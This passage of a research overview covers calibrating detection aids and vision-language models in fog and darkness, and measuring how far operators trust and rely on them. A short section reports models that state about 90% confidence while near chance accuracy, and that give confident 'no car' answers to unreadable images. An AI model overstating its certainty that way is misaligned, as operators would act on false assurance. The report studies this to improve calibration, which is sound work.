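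A correction fitted in clear conditions doesn't always work in other conditions. When the team tested everyday photographs that differed more from the original data, isotonic regression raised the same calibration error from 16.4 to 17.2, though a second measure improved. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, notes that temperature scaling and similar methods assume labelled examples from the same conditions. Engineers don't have those examples when an aid is first used in a new kind of fog.

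Recalibration can look almost perfect when it is tested under the same conditions it was fitted to. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that isotonic regression reduced Faster R-CNN's ECE on ordinary street images from 0.085 to 0.000012. An error this small would be surprising on images that were not used in the fitting, and it can't be used to predict performance in fog.

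### Thresholds that change with the weather

Taylor and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each kind of weather, using a method called conformal risk control. For each condition they took a set of images with known objects and chose the highest threshold that kept misses within a budget. If there are n images, R is the average share of objects missed per image and α is the budget, the threshold must satisfy

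[n/(n + 1)] × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term is a safety margin that shrinks as the number of images grows. With 100 images and a budget of 20%, R can be at most 19.2%.

On new DAWN images, this method kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4% in every kind of weather, including fog, where the single threshold had failed. The detector raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night in BDD100K, keeping misses within the same limit meant accepting 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make a display almost unusable.

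The guarantee of missing at most one object in five applies only to the average over many images, so the detector can still miss every object in a particular one. It also assumes that new images come from the same mix as the calibration images. Fog thicker than any in the calibration set would violate that assumption. The method requires the type of weather as an input and does not limit false alarms. If the detector misses 11% of objects whatever the threshold, the method cannot reduce misses to 10%.

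The team therefore proposes letting users choose how many false alarms, λ, they would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being real, showing it causes 1 − p false alarms on average, and hiding it causes p misses, which are equivalent to λp false alarms. The software should therefore show the box when p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10.

With this balance between misses and false alarms, setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather brought almost no benefit, as the combined penalty for both errors was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. Weather-dependent thresholds are useful for holding the miss rate steady, but not necessarily for finding the best trade-off. In DAWN's fog, the probabilities were also too low, since 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% threshold were real. An operator therefore cannot assume that scores in fog are always too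 high.

### Models that state their confidence

An image-and-language model gives text answers to questions about a picture, and a user can ask it to state its confidence. Its internal confidence is a different quantity, which researchers calculate from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers or words.

Fauzan and Surya measured both kinds of confidence while they thickened artificial fog. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. These are the results for two of the models on 300 of the photographs:

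| Visibility | Qwen3-VL-2B: correct | Qwen3-VL-2B: stated confidence | InternVL3.5-2B: correct | InternVL3.5-2B: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 99% | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| 62.5 m | 98% | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 93% | 69% | 90% |
| 7.8 m | 36% | 89% | 30% | 92% |
| 1.95 m | 22% | 90% | 26% | 94% |

Of the four models that stated usable numbers, only the largest, Qwen3-VL-4B, became much less confident in fog. Its average confidence in the thickest fog was 61%, still about twice its accuracy. Asking for a low number if the image was unclear did not help. With that instruction, Qwen3-VL-2B's average confidence in the thickest fog was 96%.

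Giving the models an option to decline worked better. When the choices included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the same four models chose it on 85% to 97% of questions at 7.8 metres. Qwen3-VL-2B declined 85% of the time with this wording but only 53% with "I don't know". The fifth model, SmolVLM2, chose the longer option on 96% of clean images, so its refusals were little help in telling whether an image was unclear.

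In the thickest fog, the researchers asked yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was "Yes", such as whether a marked car was a car. Three of the models almost always answered "No", with an average internal confidence of at least 92%, and they hardly ever declined to answer. A user would therefore get a confident "no car" from an image with no usable information.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found a similar gap in darkened photographs of food. In severe low light, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while its average stated confidence was still 87%. Its internal confidence was more useful in milder conditions, where the probability that a random correct answer had higher internal confidence than a random incorrect one was usually above 90%. In severe low light, this fell to 62%, which is not clearly better than chance.

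Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, used since 2017 to correct overconfident image classifiers. The setting that suited clean images doubled the log-odds of each score. This turned 90% into 98.8%, close to the model's accuracy on those images, but it also turned 87% into about 98%. In severe low light, the scaling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.65 to 0.76.

Larger models can have the same problem. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) found that three early commercial models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, became less accurate and less well calibrated as images became more corrupted. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), corrupted inputs reduced Gemini 2.5's accuracy from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its internal confidence only from 99.7% to 98.5%. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) had models rate their confidence as low, medium or high. When the researchers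 corrupted text, images and sound together, the share of wrong answers with a "high" rating rose from 17% to 32%. The two 2026 studies mix several kinds of input, so they do not isolate the effect of poor visibility.

Calibration also varies widely between models even when inputs aren't corrupted. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured an ECE of about 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, but 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) improved the calibration of stated confidence by training models on images with key objects altered to different degrees. For small models operating in the dark, Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model answers instead of relying on its confidence afterwards. The Tesla crashes show that such a check can also be wrong about the conditions.

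## How much reliance is warranted when visibility falls

How much an operator should rely on the aid depends on both the aid's reliability and how well the operator can do without it, so an accurate reliability figure alone is not enough to decide. Poor visibility can affect the operator, the aid or both.

Fog degrades only the operator's view if the operator watches video while the aid works from radar, but it degrades both if they work from the same video. Radar interference degrades only the aid's sensing if the operator is looking at a nearby vehicle through a clear window. An accurate reliability figure would fall whenever the aid's sensing is degraded, but that alone doesn't show that the operator should rely on the aid less.

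### Combining the aid's evidence with one's own

Suppose the operator can see the patch by the tree line and also has a graded score from the aid. Each source gives some amount of evidence for a vehicle, measured in standard deviations of its own noise, and the two sources err independently. The operator adds them with weights w_p (person) and w_a (aid). A vehicle raises the total by w_p·d'person + w_a·d'aid on average, and the total has a standard deviation of √(w_p² + w_a²). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the d' of the combination. It is highest when each weight is proportional to that source's d', and then

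combined d' = √(d'person² + d'aid²).

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) takes this rule from work published in 1964. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) uses it to calculate the best performance a person and an aid could reach together. The table applies the rule to made-up values of d'. The percentages show how often the person and the aid would each be right alone with an unbiased threshold.

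| Condition | Operator's d' | Aid's d' | Aid's weight ÷ operator's | Combined d' | Combined d' with clear-air weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.0 (84%) | 1.5 (77%) | 0.75 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Only the operator's view degraded | 0.5 (60%) | 1.5 (77%) | 3 | 1.58 | 1.30 |
| Only the aid's sensing degraded | 2.0 (84%) | 0.5 (60%) | 0.25 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Both halved | 1.0 (69%) | 0.75 (65%) | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

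When fog halves both d' values, the aid's accuracy drops from 77% to 65%, but its weight relative to the operator's should stay the same. If the operator's d' fell to 0.5 and the aid's only to 1.0, the aid would be less accurate than in clear air but should get twice the operator's weight. A lower stated reliability therefore does not by itself justify relying on the aid less.

The last column gives the combined d' if the operator keeps using the clear-air weights. When only the aid's sensing is degraded, the combined d' is 1.90, which is lower than the operator's alone. When only the operator's view is degraded, it is 1.30, which is lower than the aid's alone.

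These weights apply to raw evidence. A well-calibrated probability already reflects how good the aid's evidence is, so the operator should not discount it again for fog. Suppose half of all scenes contain a vehicle. If the aid gives a calibrated score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and the operator's own look suggests odds of 1 to 2, the operator should multiply the two, which gives 4.5 to 1, or 82%. In fog, such an aid would give fewer scores of 90% and more near 50%, which hardly change the odds.

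### When both work from the same camera

The rule assumes that the operator and the aid make independent errors, but when they share a camera, fog that hides a vehicle can make both miss it. Meyer and Kuchar warn that people and aids often have correlated information, which reduces the possible benefit.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, measure this overlap as the share of the aid's evidence that the person already has. Applying their model to the last row of the table, where the operator's d' is 1.0 and the aid's is 0.75, gives a best combined d' of 1.25 with no overlap and 1.08 when half of the aid's evidence is shared. When all of it is shared, the aid adds nothing.

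An operator who treats shared evidence as independent counts it twice. With complete overlap, this lowers the combined d' to 0.95, slightly below the operator's own 1.0. Giving the aid half as much weight would raise it to 0.98. Kong and colleagues conclude that full trust is not always best, because some under-trust can protect an operator who overlooks the overlap. In their model, a more capable aid can make such an operator less accurate once more than half of the evidence is shared.

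Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that when the errors of two sources are correlated above a certain level, no way of combining their answers and confidence scores can beat the better source. Their simple formula for that limit is exact only when accuracy is close to chance, so an engineer could not use it to set a cut-off for a particular camera. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did somewhat worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

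Two aids with the same accuracy can warrant different amounts of reliance. When an operator is watching foggy video, an aid that uses radar provides evidence that the video lacks. An equally accurate aid that uses the same video may mostly repeat what the operator has already seen.

### When the aid only says yes or no

An aid that only draws a box or leaves it out does not show whether the evidence was strong or barely passed the threshold. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best d' that a person could reach with such an aid, and fitted an approximate formula to the results:

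combined d' ≈ √(d'person² + d'aid² − 0.3 × d'person × d'aid).

In clear air, this lowers the combined d' from 2.50 to about 2.31. When only the operator's view is degraded, the combined d' falls from 1.58 to about 1.51, so the operator adds almost nothing to the aid's own 1.5.

Operators make the best use of a yes-or-no aid when they require less evidence of their own to report a target after an alarm, and more after a silence. Suppose half of all scenes contain a vehicle, both kinds of error are equally serious, and the aid has a d' of 1.5 with an unbiased threshold. An operator with a clear view (d' = 2.0) should then reject about 65% of the aid's false alarms, but would also reject 5% of its correct ones. An operator with a very poor view (d' = 0.5) should reject only about 1% of the false alarms. Following the aid blindly is close to the best policy for this second operator, so good use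 of the aid would look like blind reliance.

Fog can also weaken the evidence from a silence more than the evidence from an alarm. In the first worked example of signal detection, fog lowered the aid's hit rate from 90% to 60% and left its false alarm rate at 10%. An alarm multiplies the odds of a vehicle by 9 in clear air and by 6 in fog. A silence divides them by 9 in clear air but only by 2.25 in fog. The operator should therefore take the aid's boxes almost as seriously as before, but search the unmarked parts of the picture much more carefully.

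People do not come close to these ideals even in simple tasks. In three experiments with 113 adults, Bartlett and McCarley asked participants whether images made of orange and blue dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of 3. The aid raised their d' by about 0.5, but left it about 1.0 below what they could have achieved by combining their own judgments with the aid's in the best possible way. On average they also did worse than if they had always followed whichever was more sensitive, themselves or the aid, though the third experiment left some doubt about this. In two of the experiments the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, but this brought no measurable benefit.

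*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports similarly inefficient use of an aid by people comparing faces. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, found that people came closer to the best possible performance as the aid became less reliable, because the best strategy with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it. So an operator who seems to use an aid more efficiently in fog may not have become better at judging it.

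### Choosing between doing the task and delegating it

Sometimes the operator cannot combine two opinions and must either do the task or hand it to the aid. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, define over-trust and under-trust for this choice, which they studied in a drone inspection task. They use four probabilities:

- P_auto is the probability that the aid will succeed, or its actual reliability.
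- P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto.
- P_man is the probability that the user will succeed manually.
- P̂_man is the user's estimate of P_man, or self-confidence.

Over-trust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto.

Under-trust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto.

A user over-trusts an aid when they believe it is better at the task than they are, but they are actually better. They under-trust it when they believe they are better, but the aid actually is. A researcher can infer the user's belief from what the user chooses, but needs separate estimates of the user's and the aid's actual performance (P_man and P_auto) to tell whether that belief is mistaken.

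Given the accuracies in the table above, the operator should delegate only when their own view is degraded and the aid's is not, since the aid is then right 77% of the time and the operator 60%. When fog halves both values of d', the operator is still slightly more accurate, at 69% against 65%. A display that showed only the aid's decline would leave out the operator's, which also matters to the decision.

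The definitions classify users' choices more precisely than their trust. Suppose a user knows that an aid is right 70% of the time. The user would succeed 80% of the time alone but expects only 60%, and so delegates. This counts as over-trust, although the user trusts the aid the right amount and is only underconfident in their own ability. A user who can barely see and believes a 77% reliable aid to be 95% reliable is not over-trusting by this definition, because delegating is still the better choice. In fog, users may misjudge their own decline as easily as the aid's, and correcting the aid's reliability figure would not fix their misjudgment of themselves.

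### Time, workload and the cost of errors

Comparing only success rates leaves out the burden of each choice. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying P_man by a coefficient γ, which is below 1 when the user has reasons to avoid the manual task, such as another job that needs attention. In clear air the operator is right 84% of the time and the aid 77%. With γ = 0.9, the operator's rate is adjusted to about 76%, which makes delegating the better choice. Researchers would have to estimate γ independently, from experiments, because otherwise they could pick a value to justify almost any choice.

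Consulting an aid can also take time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had 36 students sort shapes into near-circles and ellipses with an aid that was right 82% of the time, one that was right 50% of the time, or no aid, in random order. The 82% aid improved accuracy on shapes that were hard to tell apart but made no significant difference on easy ones. That fits the combination rule, under which an aid adds most when the person's own evidence is weak. But students were slower with either aid than without one, so on the easy shapes the 82% aid slowed them without a clear gain in accuracy. Meyer and Kuchar note, however, that even an aid with low sensitivity may be worth having if it makes the work easier.

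Success rates also weight all errors equally. Suppose that in 200 foggy scenes the operator would miss 40 vehicles and raise 10 false alarms, while the aid would miss 10 and raise 40. Both are right 75% of the time, so neither delegating to the aid nor relying on the operator would be wrong under Okamura and Yamada's inequalities. But if a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the operator's errors do 410 units of harm and the aid's do 140. Delegating would then be better, and could remain so even if the operator were a little more accurate.

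The operator could instead become less cautious. If correct answers carry no cost, Meyer and Kuchar's formula for the best threshold requires evidence that favours a target by a factor of

[(1 − base rate)/base rate] × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss).

At a 5% base rate, this factor is 19 if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and 1 if a miss is 19 times as harmful. An operator who accepts many doubtful boxes may therefore have little trust in the aid and be responding sensibly to the danger of a miss.

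### How reliable must augmented-reality cues be?

In the theory above, a person who weighs an aid correctly never does worse with it than without it. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) tested how reliable an aid must be to help in practice. The study simulated an augmented-reality system, which overlays symbols on the user's view, by placing tank icons on still pictures of grassland. Participants had to click on every tank as quickly and accurately as they could, with no time limit.

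The analysis covered 140 people, 83 of them students and 57 recruited online. Each first searched nine scenes without icons, then worked with six simulated systems with reliabilities of 25%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 100%. Participants knew that some systems were more accurate than others. The systems' errors were misses (tanks without icons) for one group and false alarms (houses with icons) for the other.

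"Reliability" meant something different in each group. Every system had 36 items to mark correctly or incorrectly across its nine scenes. In the miss group, 25% reliability meant that 9 of 36 tanks had icons, so the hit rate was 25% and every icon was right. In the false alarm group, it meant that all 9 tanks had icons but so did 27 houses, so the hit rate was 100% but only a quarter of the icons were right.

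Participants never overlooked more tanks when some icons were missing than when there were no icons. They searched for longer as the icons became less complete, and found the unmarked tanks themselves. Even fairly uncommon false icons made participants overlook more tanks than they did with no icons. As false icons became more common, participants spent less time searching each scene. Overall, the false alarm group was more than four times as likely to miss a tank and twice as likely to click on something that was not one.

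The false alarm group had fewer tanks to find, which may explain part of this difference, since people tend to overlook rare targets more often. Even so, the results are evidence against a single minimum reliability. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate by Wickens and Dixon that aids start to do harm below about 70–75% reliability. In Monfort and colleagues' experiment, the minimum depended on the type of error, the tank's distance and whether the aim was to find more tanks or to search faster.

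Distance degraded the participants' view but did not change the reliability of the scripted icons. False icons did more damage among distant tanks, and the icons had to be more reliable there to improve on unaided search. The combination rule implies instead that people should gain most from an aid when they have the least evidence of their own. Participants could not easily check a distant icon, and false icons may have drawn their attention away from real tanks. Meyer and Kuchar leave this distraction out of their calculations because they assume that an alert does not change the evidence a person collects. Monfort and colleagues suggest marking only the closer targets when a system cannot mark distant ones reliably enough, and telling users to search the distance themselves.

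The experiment did not include fog, darkness or partly hidden tanks, and the researchers thought people might cope less well with missing icons in a harder search. Participants rated their trust after working with each system. At the same stated reliability, the two groups gave similar ratings, even though false icons had made one group much worse at finding tanks.

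## How trust calibration is measured in experiments

As the tank-search experiment suggests, trust ratings alone do not show whether people trust an aid the right amount. Measuring trust calibration also requires knowing how reliable the aid is under the conditions participants face.

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, applied this requirement to more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. They excluded, for example, studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because a rise in trust could be an improvement or a mistake if nobody knows what the system can do.

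### Building the experiment

In a typical experiment, participants look for targets in a series of images while an aid marks some of them. The researcher sets the aid's reliability, makes some images foggy or cluttered, and tells only some participants how reliable the aid is.

Researchers often script the aid, deciding beforehand which images it will get right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 15 used real AI systems and 7 used simulated ones. Scripting lets researchers set the aid's reliability exactly and show every participant the same errors. They can also degrade the participant's view without changing the aid, for example by adding fog while keeping the aid 90% reliable.

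A scripted aid cannot show how a real one fails. Real aids tend to err on difficult images, often the same ones the operator finds difficult. A scripted aid whose errors are random will also get obvious cases wrong, which may affect trust differently. Wilson, Long and colleagues, in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, cite earlier work suggesting that trust falls when an aid gets a seemingly easy target wrong.

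The researcher also has to decide whether to give feedback. Feedback can make the informed and uninformed groups more alike, as it may have done in Schuler's experiment. Without it, participants can still spot some of the aid's errors in clear images, but far fewer in fog. Uninformed participants therefore have less evidence of how reliable the aid is when they work in fog, even though the procedure is the same.

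A manipulation check tests whether participants noticed what the researcher changed. For example, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that 73.8% of participants who were given help in judging an AI's confidence scores correctly identified an overconfident AI. If most participants fail such a check, an unchanged trust rating does not show that reliability is unimportant to them.

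Trust also requires something to be at stake. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found an element of risk in 78% of the user studies they reviewed, but participants usually stood only to gain or lose points. Much more is at stake for an operator whose report could lead to a missile strike on a farm truck. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field experiments among the 96 papers they reviewed.

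### Why average trust is not enough

In this invented example, an aid is right on 90% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones. Three groups estimate how many of its next 100 answers will be right in each condition, and everyone in a group gives the same estimates.

| Group | Estimate in clear air | Estimate in fog | Average estimate | Slope | Average size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
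| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 15 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 55 | 1 | 20 |

Groups A and B have the same average trust, which equals the aid's average reliability, but only group A is calibrated. Group B trusts the aid too little in clear air and too much in fog, and the two errors cancel out in the average.

The slope shows how far trust follows reliability:

slope = (estimate in clear air − estimate in fog) / (reliability in clear air − reliability in fog).

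To measure what Lee and See call resolution, or how well differences in trust match differences in the automation's capability, a researcher needs at least two levels of actual reliability. If participants see only clear images, an estimate of 90 percent reliability could come from someone who knows the aid well or from someone who would say 90 percent about any aid.

Group C has a perfect slope, but its estimates are 20 points too low in both conditions. Mehrotra and colleagues raise the same problem with studies that check only whether trust moves in the right direction. The researcher should also report the size of the gap, calculated for each person before averaging. If half of a group said 90 in fog and the other half said 30, the average would be the correct 60, even though everyone was wrong by 30.

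These calculations work because the estimates and the aid's reliability are both percentages. A score of 5 on a seven-point trust scale has no equivalent in percent, so researchers can see whether trust scores rise with reliability but cannot calculate the gap between the two. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) aim to solve this problem by measuring trust, reliance and system capability on ratio scales, which have a true zero and equal steps.

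Putting trust and trustworthiness on a common scale does not help if the scores are poor estimates. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that subtracts a score for the system's trustworthiness from a score for the user's trust and counts a large positive gap as over-trust. After 15 sessions, they found that the trustworthiness score started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task. An observer's judgments then moved the score up or down, so it did not measure how often the system was right. A scripted recognition aid avoids this problem because the researcher knows every answer.

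### What participants report

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty measures of trust. The most cited questionnaire is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, in which participants rate 12 statements. The statements cover the system's reliability and integrity, and whether it is deceptive or likely to cause harm. The checklist therefore measures a broad attitude, some of which may have little to do with visibility, since fog makes a recognition aid less accurate but no more deceptive.

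Participants usually complete long questionnaires after a block of trials or at the end, so the answers cannot show when trust changed. A single question, such as "How much do you trust this system?", takes seconds to answer, so researchers can ask it repeatedly. However, they often write their own version, which makes results hard to compare. Researchers can also ask participants at intervals whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. This tracks changes closely but does not measure the absolute level of trust.

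Questionnaires also differ in the kind of trust they measure. Trait trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which researchers measure before the task. State trust is the person's trust in a particular system at a given time.

Researchers can ask participants to estimate the aid's reliability and compare their estimates with its actual reliability, as in the example above. But an estimate captures a belief about competence, and Kohn and colleagues caution against using it as the only measure of trust. In disclosure experiments, an informed participant may also simply repeat the number on the screen. Researchers could reduce this problem by adding a question about a condition that the stated figure does not cover.

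### What participants do

The most direct test of reliance is to let participants choose between doing a task themselves and handing it to the aid. Mehrotra and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants decided how many road images to give to an automated pothole inspector. Researchers can compare such choices with the allocation that would have produced the best results. But the choice also depends on self-confidence and workload, and can hide changes in trust. For example, someone who expects to be right 60% of the time alone may delegate to an aid they believe is 90% reliable, and still delegate after lowering that estimate to 75%.

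When participants make the final decision themselves, researchers often record the agreement fraction, which is how often the final answer matches the aid's. They may also record the switch fraction, which is how often participants change their first answer after seeing the aid's. Neither measure shows whether following the aid was right.

Two operators can agree with an aid equally often even if only one of them can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. For example, an aid might get 60 of 100 foggy images right and 40 wrong. The first operator accepts 54 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones. The second accepts 36 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, which is 60% of each. Both have agreed with the aid on 60 images. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses lawyers' use of AI, therefore recommends measuring both how often users accept correct output and how often they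 catch incorrect output.

Even with these rates, researchers cannot tell whether the aid influenced anyone, because the operator may have reached the same answer alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. This lets researchers calculate two further measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that participants correct when the aid is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that they keep when the aid is wrong. However, answering first makes participants examine the image, while an operator in the field may see the box immediately and look no further.

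Trust ratings and behaviour can lead to different conclusions. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) tested automation that was 95%, 85% or 70% accurate, without telling participants these figures. Trust ratings followed accuracy, but a behavioural measure based on agreement and switching did not. A researcher with only the behavioural data might have concluded that participants had not noticed the differences in accuracy.

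Signal detection measures can show how an aid changes a person's decisions. For example, when the aid raises an alarm, an operator might report a vehicle in 90% of scenes that contain one and 50% of scenes that don't. When the aid is silent, those rates might be 50% and 10%. The operator's sensitivity is 1.28 in both cases, but the response criterion rises from −0.64 after an alarm to 0.64 after a silence. This means the operator is using the aid's answer but not seeing the vehicles any better.

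The size of this shift, 1.28, measures how much weight the operator gives the aid. The best shift would be about 3.4 if the aid has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, half of the scenes contain vehicles, misses and false alarms are equally serious, and the aid and operator make independent errors. If fog cuts the aid's hit rate to 60%, the best shift falls to 2.0, but if fog also halves the operator's own sensitivity, it rises to 4.1. A larger shift in fog may therefore be a sensible response to a poor view. The measure also needs many trials, since this aid would raise only five false alarms in 100 clear scenes.

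Researchers can also measure the sensitivity of the person and the aid together. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* had participants look for knives in X-ray images with and without an aid that was 93% reliable, and compared the results with statistical models of ideal teamwork. This method measures the aid's practical benefit, but a poor result does not show whether participants gave the aid too much weight or too little, because both lower joint sensitivity.

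### Gaze and physiological signs

Questionnaires interrupt the task and give only occasional readings, as *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* points out. Eye tracking, heart monitoring and brain recording can run continuously. Gaze is probably the easiest to interpret in a recognition task, because it shows whether the operator checks a marked patch or searches the unmarked areas. But an operator may look at a foggy patch for longer just because it is hard to see.

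Heart rate and skin conductance are less direct measures of trust. Kohn and colleagues link both to perceived risk as well as trust, and Ding and colleagues note that heart rate reflects stress but not necessarily trust. Walker and colleagues treat construct validity, whether a measure captures what it is supposed to, as the main criterion for any measure of trust, and even very precise heart rate readings could fail to meet it.

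### Two US Army experiments

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether trust questionnaires predict how aviators behave. Seventeen Army aviators, averaging about 2,200 flight hours, completed four five-minute simulator trials in which they had to track a target, monitor systems, handle communications and manage resources at the same time.

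Automation could take over any of these tasks. Its reliability was set at 70% in two trials and 90% in the other two. The aviators completed a trait trust questionnaire before the trials. After each trial, they completed the 12-item checklist as a measure of state trust. Software recorded how long they left the automation on, and whether they had started it themselves or after a prompt.

Aviators with higher trait trust also reported higher state trust. Each additional point on the trait questionnaire was associated with 1.38 more points on the state trust checklist, though this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Neither kind of trust predicted how much the aviators used the automation or whether they started it unprompted or after a prompt. They used it about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. They started it unprompted more often for tracking and resource management,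 and followed prompts more often when their workload was high.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires are not enough to predict use. The experiment supports this only weakly, because 17 people are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. Even if the sample had shown no correlation between trait trust and use, a true correlation of almost 0.5 in either direction would have been plausible.

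Using the automation equally at the 70% and 90% levels may have been reasonable. Scores rose by about one point for every 10% increase in use, so even the 70% version may have been worth using. The published results do not compare trust ratings at the two levels, so they cannot show whether trust was calibrated.

In the earlier experiment by Wilson and colleagues, changing an aid's reliability did not change trust as intended. The team wanted a dependable way to raise or lower trust for later research on fatigue. Twenty-two Army drone operators each flew an hour-long simulated mission, searching a busy civilian area for an important target. They also had to confirm or reject the aid's alerts about possible armoured personnel carriers. The aid was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate for the other 11.

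Neither of two trust questionnaires showed a difference between the groups. The effect was less than 0.2 standard deviations, while the team had planned for 1.0. (For one questionnaire, the report prints a t statistic of 3.0 with a p-value of 0.77. These cannot both be right, but a t of 0.30 would fit.)

The operators did seem to notice the manipulation. Those with the 90% aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, although an aid can be consistently wrong. They also agreed more strongly that they would believe the system over themselves when uncertain, but this single item is weak evidence of a difference in trust, given that two full questionnaires showed no difference.

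The pandemic had prevented the team from recruiting the planned 34 people. With 11 in each group, the experiment had about a 40% chance of missing even an effect of the size it was designed to detect. Each operator also used only one version of the aid, so none could compare the two. In ten alerts, the versions would differ by about two errors. The difference in trust seemed larger among the most tired operators, but splitting the 22 operators by reliability and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average. The experiment shows that a researcher cannot set trust just by setting reliability, though it does not rule out an effect of reliability on trust.

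### Are researchers measuring one thing or two?

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. For example, researchers have used how often people follow an AI's advice as evidence of both.

Definitions of trust calibration also conflict. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) includes both trust judgments and reliance in it, and says both should follow the system's actual capability. *From Process to Evidence* limits calibration to the match between a user's confidence and the tool's capability, and treats accepting or rejecting an answer as a separate decision. Raees and Papangelis also want separate measures, because high trust does not show that a user can tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

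Fog strengthens the case for measuring trust calibration separately from reliance on individual answers. An operator who can see almost nothing may know that the aid is right 77% of the time and follow every answer. The operator's trust is calibrated, and following the aid may be the best available policy. But because the operator catches none of the aid's errors, a measure based on individual answers would record over-reliance in 23% of cases. An operator with a clear view could catch nearly every error and still badly underestimate the aid's overall reliability.

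Benk and Sokol also object that trust calibration assumes a decision with fixed goals and options and a known correct answer. A 2024 framework by Ziyang Guo and others, which compares users with an ideal decision-maker, might answer this, but Benk and Sokol argue that it works only once the decision problem is settled. Their objection is weaker in recognition experiments, where a vehicle is either there or not. Comparing an operator in fog with an ideal decision-maker would also be fair if both had the same poor view. The objection is more serious when the operator must decide what to do about the vehicle.

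A more basic problem with self-assessed calibration is that it may reflect how much people trust a system rather than whether that trust is warranted. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system of their choice. Participants rated whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. People who trusted their system more also considered their trust better calibrated (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), and those people reported relying on it more (0.60).

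The survey did not measure any system's performance or record which systems people had chosen. Rehman acknowledges that perceived calibration can differ from actual calibration, and that people who trust a system may be confident in their trust even when it is excessive. In the invented example, everyone in group B could sincerely report that their trust was well calibrated. Self-assessment may help explain why people stop checking an aid, but it cannot replace a comparison with the aid's actual reliability.

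### Isolating the effect of a stated figure

If trust drops in real fog, a researcher cannot tell whether the cause is the operator's poorer view, the aid's extra errors or a lower stated reliability on the display. Experiments can separate these causes by varying visibility, actual reliability and stated reliability independently. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* applies this approach to two factors, comparing three alarm formats at different levels of reliability.

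With two levels of each factor, there are eight combinations. Images are clear or foggy, a scripted aid is right 90% or 60% of the time, and participants either know the correct figure or do not. The researcher can then calculate the slope between trust and reliability separately for informed and uninformed participants in each kind of visibility. The results might look like this:

| Visibility (made-up results) | Slope without a figure | Slope with the correct figure | Effect of disclosure |
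|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Foggy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

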